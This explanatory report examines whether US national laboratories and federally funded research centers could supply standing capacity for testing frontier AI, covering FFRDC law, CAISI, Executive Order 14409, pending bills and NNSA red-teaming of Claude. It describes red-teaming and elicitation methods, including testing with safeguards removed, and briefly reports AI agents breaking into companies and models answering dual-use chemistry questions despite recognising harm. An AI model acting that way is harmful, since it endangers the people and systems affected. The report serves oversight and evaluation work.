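# National laboratories and federally funded research centers as standing capacity for evaluating frontier AI

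## What national laboratories and federally funded research centers are, and what testing a frontier model takes

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that a US federal agency funds and an outside contractor runs under a long-term agreement. Sixteen of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories are FFRDCs, including the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Federal employees run the seventeenth, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Other FFRDCs work on air traffic control, Army planning, cancer and radio astronomy.

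Several proposals would have some of these institutions also evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The government's AI testing center is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The laboratories and centers could supply CAISI with specialists, take over some of its work, or have no role in testing. Which option makes sense depends partly on what an FFRDC legally is and partly on what the testing involves.

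### Why the government created them

In the Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, Gallo (2026) traces these centers to the Second World War. The government needed more physicists and engineers than the civil service could recruit, so it paid contractors to run laboratories. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge began this way, as parts of the atomic bomb project. Because contractors employed the staff, many federal limits on pay and hiring did not apply.

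After the war, officials wanted to keep such groups together and to get advice from people with nothing to sell. An Air Force choosing between two missile designs, for example, would not want to rely on engineers who worked for one of the manufacturers. According to MITRE's *FFRDCs*, a primer from a nonprofit that operates several of the centers, an FFRDC neither markets nor makes what the government has to buy, and this separation from the market was as important as the expertise. The Air Force set up RAND in the late 1940s, and in 1951 Lincoln Laboratory grew out of MIT's wartime radar work.

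The number of centers peaked at 74 in 1969. It then fell as private industry and the civil service acquired skills that only the centers had once had, and as some operators left the arrangement to compete for ordinary contracts.

### How a center works

The agency that funds an FFRDC and sets its purpose is the sponsor. The company, university or nonprofit that runs it is the operator. Their sponsoring agreement must state the center's purpose, who owns what if the relationship ends, and whether the center may take work from anyone else. Sandia, for instance, spent $3.2 billion in research money from its sponsor, the Energy Department, and $1.2 billion from the Defense Department in fiscal 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*.

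An agreement lasts up to five years. Before renewing it, the sponsor must review whether the need still exists, whether someone else could meet it, and whether the center has stayed objective, current in its field and quick to respond. The head of the agency then decides whether to renew. In practice these relationships last for decades. Gallo notes that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

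A center can keep operating when its contractor changes. In 2018 the Energy Department gave the contract to run Los Alamos to a new partnership, Triad National Security, after concerns about the previous contractor's performance, including on health and safety. The University of California was part of both the old team and the new one. Changing contractors is slow. The department estimated in 2009 that a competition took about 18 months of its staff's time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million.

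MITRE and RAND operate FFRDCs but are not FFRDCs themselves, though people often speak as if they were. MITRE (2025) lists six centers that it runs, for sponsors including the Defense Department, the Federal Aviation Administration and NIST. RAND runs four, one each for the Army, the Air Force and Homeland Security, and one for the rest of the defense establishment. Both organizations also do work outside their centers, so a report that "RAND tested a model" leaves open whether one of its FFRDCs did the testing for a sponsor or RAND did it on its own account. The legal duties of an FFRDC apply only in the first case.

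### What the law requires of them

Those duties come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules. Under section *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a center gets access to government and supplier data "beyond that which is common to the normal contractual relationship", including sensitive data and companies' trade secrets. It also gets unusual access to government employees and facilities.

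In return, the center must operate in the public interest, "with objectivity and independence", and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It must be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning business ties that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. It may not use its privileged position to compete with private firms. It can work for other agencies, but only when the private sector does not offer the work.

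This independence looks attractive for AI because a developer that hands over an unreleased model wants some assurance that the tester is not building a rival. But it is mainly independence from the market. The sponsor still funds the center, defines its mission and decides on renewal, and under the regulation the center is expected to withhold nothing from the sponsor.

Business funded less than 1% of the centers' R&D spending in fiscal 2025, or $257 million of $31.8 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*.

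The ban on competing does not cover the parent organization's other activities, so MITRE and RAND can do outside work. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (the Defense Department has used that second name since 2025) lets three defense centers that function mainly as research laboratories, including Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, respond to certain research solicitations. The Defense Department accepts only nonprofit operators, but the Energy Department does not require this, and official statistics classify the operators of all three weapons laboratories as industry.

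The regulation is also being rewritten. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), nearly all agencies already follow interim text, and the government formally proposed the new rules on September 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19 and no date for a final version. The interim text, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps all of the duties above and is, if anything, firmer on competition. The older policy section only disclaims any government "intent" that centers compete using their special access, while under the new one they "must not" do so.

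### Types and budgets

As of February 2026 there were 41 FFRDCs, by Gallo's count. Twelve agencies sponsor or co-sponsor them, with Energy responsible for 16 and Defense for 10. The government sorts them into three types:

- Research and development laboratories (26 centers) develop and prototype new technology. All the Energy Department's centers are of this type.
- Study and analysis centers (10) advise agencies on policy and strategy. RAND's four belong here.
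- System engineering and integration centers (5) help agencies specify complex systems and check that they work. Two of MITRE's are the National Security Engineering Center, for Defense, and the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, for NIST.

The system engineering type comes closest to AI evaluation on paper, since the Defense Department defines it to include testing and verifying performance. But the research laboratories have most of the money and laboratory space.

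Federal agencies funded over $31 billion of research and development at FFRDCs in fiscal 2024, or 17% of all federally financed R&D, up from 5% in 1953. The table gives Gallo's figures for the centers that come up most often in discussions of AI testing.

| Center | Sponsor | Operator | Federally funded R&D, fiscal 2024 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | Energy | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | 4,584.0 |
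| Los Alamos | Energy | Triad National Security | 3,918.3 |
| Lawrence Livermore | Energy | Lawrence Livermore National Security | 2,188.8 |
| Oak Ridge | Energy | UT-Battelle | 2,091.2 |
| National Security Engineering Center | Defense | MITRE | 1,431.7 |
| RAND's four centers combined | Defense (three), Homeland Security (one) | RAND | 234.6 |
| Software Engineering Institute | Defense | Carnegie Mellon University | 147.4 |
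| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | NIST | MITRE | 23.6 |

The three weapons laboratories overseen by the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) account for about a third of the national total. The only center that NIST sponsors is tiny by comparison. The Energy figures need careful reading because those laboratories count almost everything they do as R&D. When Idaho National Laboratory adopted the same practice in 2024, leaving out only manufacturing and security work, its reported spending rose from $653 million to $1.6 billion in a year, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers, by FFRDC*. None of these figures shows how much a center spends on testing AI.

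### One evaluation, from access to report

No settled procedure exists for evaluating a frontier model. Early in 2026, when CAISI asked for comments on its draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The fullest official account of the steps since then is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States. It covers tests that a computer can grade and treats adversarial testing, expert assessment and trials with human participants as separate methods. A serious evaluation of a dangerous ability would probably need those too.

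Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks, and officials want to know whether it could help someone with modest training make a biological weapon.

**Access.** The developer has to let evaluators use the model before it is released to the public. CAISI has agreements for this with several companies, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply a version with safeguards reduced or removed. With the safeguards in place, the model might refuse to answer, and evaluators would not learn what it could do for someone who got past the refusal.

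Evaluators can test a model by sending questions to the developer's own servers. This is simple, but it sends the questions outside the evaluators' facility. If the questions are secret, the model has to run at that facility instead, and the developer has to trust the evaluators with the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the developer. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments. Setting up the model there takes machine-learning engineers, and both the developer and the evaluators have secrets to protect.

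**Deciding what to measure.** Because no test can measure danger directly, evaluators need a precise definition of the ability in question and a reason to think the test captures it. A model might answer graduate-level virology questions perfectly and still be of little use to a novice whose cell cultures keep dying. Biologists and weapons specialists have to work out where real attempts fail, and so which questions are worth asking. For some weapons, this information is secret.

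The evaluators then look for existing tests or write new ones. Many public tests are saturated, meaning that the best models all score too high for the test to separate them. Others have leaked into training data, so a model may have already seen the questions. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk of leakage. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation program, which Wilson (2026) described, takes this approach by testing models on blind data that developers are not meant to train on. This kind of secrecy is unrelated to national security, and even a test of high-school algebra would need it.

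**Elicitation.** Evaluators try to draw out the model's full ability, and machine-learning skill matters most in this step. A model can score badly because it misinterpreted the prompt, refused the task, or lacked a tool that a real user would have. The evaluators therefore adjust the prompts and settings over successive runs. The International Network advises them to record every change and its effect, because if they tune the setup too closely to their own questions, the score will overstate what the model can do elsewhere.

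This makes it harder to compare models fairly. A prompt that suits one model may severely impair another's performance, so giving every model the same prompt can be less fair than it looks. The guidance requires identical scoring but allows prompts to vary when the aim is to find the upper limit of a model's ability. A biologist with no experience of language models could easily get the prompting wrong and report, in good faith, that a capable model is harmless.

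Red-teamers try to make a model do harmful or forbidden things. In this case they would be biologists who pursue a plan with the model over long conversations, asking follow-up questions and noticing mistakes. Their main contribution is judgment, because non-experts can't tell a fluent protocol with one fatal error from one that works.

An uplift study is a stronger but slower method that measures how much the model improves people's performance on a task. One group works with the model while another has only a tool such as internet search. The study requires subject experts, people who can design a trial, and volunteers. It probably wouldn't fit into six weeks unless most of the preparation was done beforehand.

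Secrecy restricts testing most when the subject is nuclear weapons. Much of the relevant knowledge is Restricted Data, a legal category open only to people with the right clearance. Only a red-teamer with that clearance can tell whether a model's answer is correct, and sharing that judgment with anyone else may reveal the secret. The red-teamers therefore need clearances, and their conversations with the model have to take place on a classified computer system.

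**Scoring.** When there are thousands of answers, evaluators usually have another language model grade them against a written rubric. This is cheap and consistent, but the grades need checking. The International Network recommends comparing them with human judgments on a representative sample, and warns that automation leads evaluators to favor whatever a machine can easily grade. Domain experts grade the sample, while machine-learning staff build the grader and look for faults, such as a software crash that counts as a wrong answer. Evaluators also need to compare scores with a human baseline or an earlier model's result, because 10% on a very hard test may be alarming.

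In their report, the evaluators explain which capabilities they measured, how they elicited them and what the results do not cover. The developer can use the findings to fix the model before release, and officials can use them to understand what capabilities to expect. Specialists from across government also give CAISI feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. The report has to draw on every kind of expertise used in the evaluation, but secrecy limits who can read it. A public version may contain little more than a conclusion, because a list of the exact weapons questions that a model answered correctly would help someone trying to build a weapon.

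Whether the model is safe enough to release also depends on how much risk people will accept, which a test score cannot determine.

### What "standing" capacity means

Standing capacity is capacity that exists before anyone knows which model it will be used to evaluate. For frontier AI, this means staff who are already employed and cleared, computers and secure rooms ready for use, signed agreements with developers, and tests that have already been tried out. The acquisition regulation lists something similar, a "quick response capability", among the aims of the long-term relationship between sponsor and center. MITRE, which operates FFRDCs, says they provide "sustainable and persistent capacity", while short, well-defined tasks belong with commercial contractors.

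An agency could instead assemble a team after something has gone wrong. The team would know what failure to look for, could recruit exactly the people the case requires, and would cost nothing in years without an incident. But the agency would have to hire those people, get them security clearances and negotiate access to the model while it is already in use. The team would also start with no record of how earlier models scored. Evaluators need those scores, from the same test with the same grading, to tell whether a new model's performance is a sudden jump or part of a steady improvement. By the time of an incident, the developer may have withdrawn the earlier models.

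A large FFRDC does not necessarily have standing capacity to evaluate AI. Los Alamos has standing capacity for nuclear weapons work, but it has the same for AI evaluation only when someone assigns staff to it, reserves the computing time and pays for both.

Congress also caps the staff-years that the Defense Department may buy from its FFRDCs each year. Gallo recounts that in 2018 defense officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that demand was far above the cap and that work was slipping into later years. The cap does not cover work for other agencies, so it might not limit an evaluation that the Commerce Department paid for. Still, a center with a backlog of years would be little help in evaluating a model due for release in six weeks.

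Permanent institutions can also stop working. In 2004, Los Alamos shut down for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, because of the mishandling of classified data and a laser accident that partly blinded a student.

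## Agencies in charge, with laboratories as specialist suppliers

Federal agencies currently run the government's testing of frontier models, and the national laboratories help when a test needs knowledge the agencies lack. CAISI tests models under agreements with developers. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and electronic spying agency, has also had the job of deciding which models are unusually good at hacking. Supporters of this arrangement want public officials to keep the authority and the laboratories to supply expertise on request.

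### CAISI's agreements with developers

The center began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It has access to unreleased models only because developers agree to provide it. Its early agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. They did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include other frontier developers.

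In May 2026 NIST added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover pre-release tests, assessment after release and joint research. They are also meant to keep the government informed about international competition. CAISI tests foreign models too, and had recently found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

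Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's primary point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. In principle, a developer can agree terms with CAISI alone and leave it to find specialists such as virologists or weapons designers.

### How the laboratories take part

The laboratories take part mainly through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The Commerce Department launched it in November 2024, with founding members including the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's May 2026 statement described the group as interagency experts on AI and national security but did not list its members. Evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests.

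In a test of whether a model could help someone design a nuclear device, for example, specialists from a weapons laboratory would help write the questions and judge the answers. CAISI would remain responsible for the evaluation and for dealing with the company.

However, a seat on a taskforce does not guarantee any staff time. The Energy Department decides how much to give AI testing, and could easily cut it if a weapons program falls behind schedule.

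### A small center with a new name

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It remains the same organization at NIST, and many people still call it CAISI.

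The US center for AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News published in November. Even the small cybersecurity center that MITRE runs for NIST received more than twice that amount in federal research money in fiscal 2024.

CAISI has no permanent director. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

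It has also become harder to tell who is in charge of the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from the news site The Information that, about six months earlier, Lutnick had invited White House officials Michael Kratsios, the science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the center with him. According to the same account, the White House now planned to move three of the center's senior officials into its own offices, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but both indicate that the White House has been taking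 a larger part in running the center, which is still formally part of Commerce.

CAISI has stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI no longer released reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Most of it concerns defending government and other important computer systems from attack. Section 3 covers the testing of frontier models, and it works as follows:

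1. The Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, part of Homeland Security) develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting CISA, the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others in the Defense Department.
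3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to get the model early and strengthen their defenses.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model, so the public release could be considerably later.

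Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the section to create mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. Developers may still feel they have little choice. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which gives Anthropic and its competitors a reason to cooperate early.

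The section does not mention the Energy Department, though the department could take part under a general phrase about coordinating with "other agencies, as appropriate". NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. This arrangement is reasonable enough for a test of hacking, since the NSA has deep expertise and is used to working with classified material. But the order creates no similar process for biological, chemical or nuclear risks, where the laboratories would have more to offer.

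Three days later Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that does give the Energy Secretary a role. The secretary is to work with defense and intelligence officials to help industry protect data centers and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this help could include joint testing, but its main purpose is to secure AI systems, not to find out what a new model can do.

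The order defines a covered frontier model only by a threshold that officials would set later, and it relies on money that agencies already have. The Congressional Research Service also noted that a major developer might decline to join the voluntary scheme, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, compiled by Rosen and O'Brien, collects staff reactions from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Theo Bearman argued that when officials decide which models to cover, they should also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities and the ability to do AI research autonomously. Otherwise the government could miss a dangerous model that is mediocre at hacking. O'Brien wanted the process to include models that companies use internally and never intend to release.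 The timing in step 3 depends on a planned release, so the process is poorly suited to models with no release date.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The official added that talks on the next steps were under way. The benchmark is classified, and under the order officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Outsiders therefore have little way of telling whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA has the staff to apply it to every model that might qualify.

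### The SI Force and its deadlines

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, a White House task force that coordinates federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). None of these officials comes from the Energy Department.

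The task force is a policy body and does not test models. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid progress in AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the members had also commissioned a study from the president's outside science advisers. The study is meant to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The second topic overlaps with work at several national laboratories, so the study could lead to a larger role for them.

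The task force's most concrete product so far is a set of deadlines. On September 29, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and reviews, but it had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies met members of the task force and agreed to several, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have had an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

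The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a reasonable target after a year in which AI agents broke into real companies. But the commitments are voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would check what the companies did.

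The accord and CAISI's testing agreements also cover different companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but had no testing agreements in May.

External auditors could eventually do some of the work that people propose for the laboratories, but an FFRDC would have difficulty becoming one. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so an FFRDC would have to compete with private firms for the work, which it is barred from doing. MITRE or RAND might be able to take such a contract outside the FFRDCs they run.

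### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who does the testing and what developers must do before release.

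| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (discussion draft) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | The developer needs the government's approval | The model has to meet government safety standards |
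| Republican backer | None | None | Maloy |

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement is a licensing system, which Executive Order 14409 disclaims. Hashim and colleagues nonetheless think the requirement would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government staff would test models before a company used them, even internally, which would address O'Brien's worry about models that are never released to the public. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months,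 which is a long time in this field.

Hashim and colleagues mention no role for national laboratories or FFRDCs in any of the three bills, but their comparison is short and could easily have left out a consultation requirement or an interagency agreement. Under the SAFE AI Act, Commerce would need many more evaluators than it has, and an obvious first step would be to borrow some from the laboratories. Under the other two bills, the laboratories' role would depend largely on whether an FFRDC could qualify as an independent verification organization. The same ban could be an obstacle if private firms also offered verification.

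None of the bills is law. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

### Why leave the agencies in charge

Supporters of this view argue that how much risk to accept is a political judgment that a test score cannot settle. They say it belongs with officials whom Congress can question and voters can indirectly remove, whereas laboratory employees work for a contractor. Even Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for the government, told FedScoop that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

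ABC News gave car safety as an example of how this can work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. Its authority comes partly from publishing results that anyone can look up. CAISI, which tests in private and reports to the president's staff, has given up that source of authority. It is still accountable to the president, but the public has much less to judge it by. Critics quoted in the same story fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the White House might bring the center more attention and money.

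A second argument is convenience for developers, which matters a great deal as long as testing is voluntary. With one agreement, a company has to explain its model and hand over sensitive details only once. This is also more secure, because each additional office with access is another place from which something could leak. Nextgov/FCW reported that Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, called CAISI "the right institutional home within government" for this work. He was praising CAISI's role in convening companies "on a voluntary basis", so he would not necessarily support putting a regulator there.

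Developers have already started to lose their single government contact. By December, a developer with a new model might have to deal with CAISI on general testing, the NSA on whether the model is covered, and the SI Force on the accord, while White House officials manage parts of CAISI itself. This does not refute the argument for one contact and may even strengthen it. But it is hard to count simplicity as an advantage of the current system, or to object that giving the Energy Department a role would add a second office.

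The most persuasive argument for this arrangement is that only a small part of an evaluation requires knowledge that hardly anyone outside the laboratories has. The rest is ordinary machine-learning work, like adjusting prompts and checking the grader, and there is no particular reason to do it at a nuclear weapons laboratory. Calling in the laboratories only for the specialized part makes good use of scarce people and leaves their main missions undisturbed. Christopher Covino, a contributor to Rosen and O’Brien, noted that the Energy Department's laboratories have test facilities for the computers that control power plants and similar equipment, and already work with the owners. He wanted the laboratories to lead in developing and testing AI systems for that equipment. This is a bigger role than supplier, but only within a field they know well.

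### What a small agency can and cannot borrow

An obvious objection is that CAISI is too small to be in charge of much. It has $10 million a year and no permanent director, yet it is supposed to test models from at least five developers in several fields. Bearman doubted that government evaluators alone could keep up with the number and pace of new models, and recommended adding qualified outside assessors. He also noted that outside evaluators working with AI companies sometimes had too little time to reach firm conclusions, which suggests that even the full 30 days may be too short. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organizations should do technical work such as building the benchmark, and with what resources.

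DualChem, a chemistry test published in October 2026, shows how CAISI uses outside expertise. The government chose the subject, and Scale AI built the test with CAISI. It has 600 questions on topics such as how to synthesize a molecule, where the same answer could help a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. According to FedScoop, Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best model got about 67% right. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use.

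That work is useful, and CAISI did not have to employ a department of chemists to get it. But the first published benchmark came 20 months after the two sides announced their partnership in February 2025. The supplier was also a private company that sells testing services to both industry and government, which is the kind of business tie that the FFRDC rules are meant to prevent. Fenkell said that Scale could do the same in any field the government cares about. If so, the laboratories may supply less than this view assumes, because an FFRDC can take work from other agencies only when the private sector does not offer it. The laboratories would be left mostly with work that involves classified knowledge or unusual facilities.

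CAISI's size is the easier weakness to fix. Raising its budget to the level of its British counterpart would cost roughly $70 million a year, about 1.5% of what Sandia spent on federally funded research in fiscal 2024. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money. Government pay limits would still make hiring hard, and security clearances take time, but Congress could solve much of the problem.

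An agency's dependence on its suppliers is harder to remove, at least for nuclear weapons. The agency needs enough knowledge of its own to ask for the right work and to notice when the answer is poor. For chemistry or hacking, CAISI could hire a few good specialists and ask a second supplier to check the first. For nuclear weapons design, nearly all the people who can judge an answer work for the Energy Department or its laboratories, and the reasons for their judgment may be Restricted Data. If they report that a model's answers are harmless, officials at Commerce would have little choice but to accept that finding, though they would still decide what to do about the model.

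## AI testing done so far at the Energy Department's laboratories

For a time, the Energy Department was formally in charge of testing frontier models for nuclear risk. President Biden gave it that job in October 2024, in his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, was to lead voluntary unclassified testing for other dangers, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

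### The 2024 order and its replacement

Biden told the department to work mainly through the NNSA, the overseer of the three weapons laboratories, and set these deadlines:

- By February 21, 2025 (120 days), the NNSA was to seek the ability to test models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risks. This meant facilities for classified and unclassified tests, automated tests with regular updates, a way for human red-teamers to use the models, and the technical and legal means to bring in companies' models quickly and securely.
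- By April 22 (180 days), it was to use these facilities to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. Where appropriate, testers would also modify the model, for example with extra training, to see whether it became more dangerous.
- By July 21 (270 days), and every year after that, the department was to send the president its findings, any corrective action it recommended, and an assessment of whether its testing methods were good enough.

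The department also had to help write a plan for classified chemical and biological evaluations by May 22, and to set up a pilot project for such tests by July 21.

These instructions come close to specifying a standing capacity, but they are weaker for the Energy Department than for the NSA. Biden wrote that the NSA "shall develop" rapid tests for hacking, while the Energy Department "shall seek to develop" them for nuclear risk. A memorandum also cannot appropriate money, and all of these deadlines fell after Biden left office.

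It is hard to tell how much of this the NNSA built. The Department of Energy states on *AI*, its web page about AI and national security, that it leads "safety testing and systematic evaluations of frontier AI models" for nuclear and radiological risk through the NNSA. It describes its role in chemical and biological assessments only as coordination across the government. The department does not name a facility or model on the page, or give any results. The page is decent evidence that some testing takes place, but no evidence that the NNSA can evaluate a new model in 30 days.

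That instruction ended on June 5, 2026, when President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of the new memorandum concerns how the military and intelligence agencies buy, use and secure AI. Its public text gives the Energy Secretary several tasks, such as helping to plan secure computing facilities and an AI "test range" for national security uses, but testing frontier models for nuclear risk is not among them. The memorandum assigns the Defense Secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence to propose standard testing methods for national security AI.

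Trump also called for a classified annex by early September, which could secretly assign the NNSA to test AI for nuclear risks. The new memorandum leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the NNSA may have continued its testing. But no public order now requires it to test any AI model or report its findings to the president.

### Red-teaming Claude on a top secret system

The NNSA's best-known testing began in April 2024, six months before Biden's order. It red-teamed Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether people could use the model for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The work took place in a top secret environment, as any test that draws on Restricted Data must, and Anthropic believed this was a first for a frontier model. The company used its existing partnership with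 Amazon's cloud business. A pilot program that ran until February 2025 also let the NNSA test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic has described this work but not its findings. It has not said how many people took part, what they asked, or whether either model gave them anything useful to a weapons designer. It attributes the red-teaming to NNSA staff and mentions national laboratories, which it does not name, only as partners in the next stage. So although this is the most prominent "laboratory" test of a frontier model, it is unclear how much of it a laboratory carried out.

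### How the NNSA shared its expertise

The next stage produced a classifier, an AI system that labels each conversation with Claude as concerning or benign. Anthropic announced it on August 21, 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). It should flag a request for help with a weapon, but not a student's question about how a reactor works.

Each side had information it could not hand over. The NNSA had to protect nuclear secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They got around this as follows:

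1. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that separate a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. Using example prompts from the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Neither side had to use real conversations.
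4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

The NNSA could therefore tell Anthropic which conversations were dangerous without always explaining why. This is a clever solution, and it should work for other subjects where the experts' reasons are secret. But the NNSA wrote its list of indicators for people outside the government, so the list may miss any questions that are dangerous for a secret reason. Adding an indicator to cover them would hint at the secret.

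This resembles the division of labor that supporters of agency-led testing want, except that the specialists worked directly with the developer.

### What zero false alarms can prove

In preliminary testing on artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic concluded that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning", but the test included too few harmless prompts to support that conclusion.

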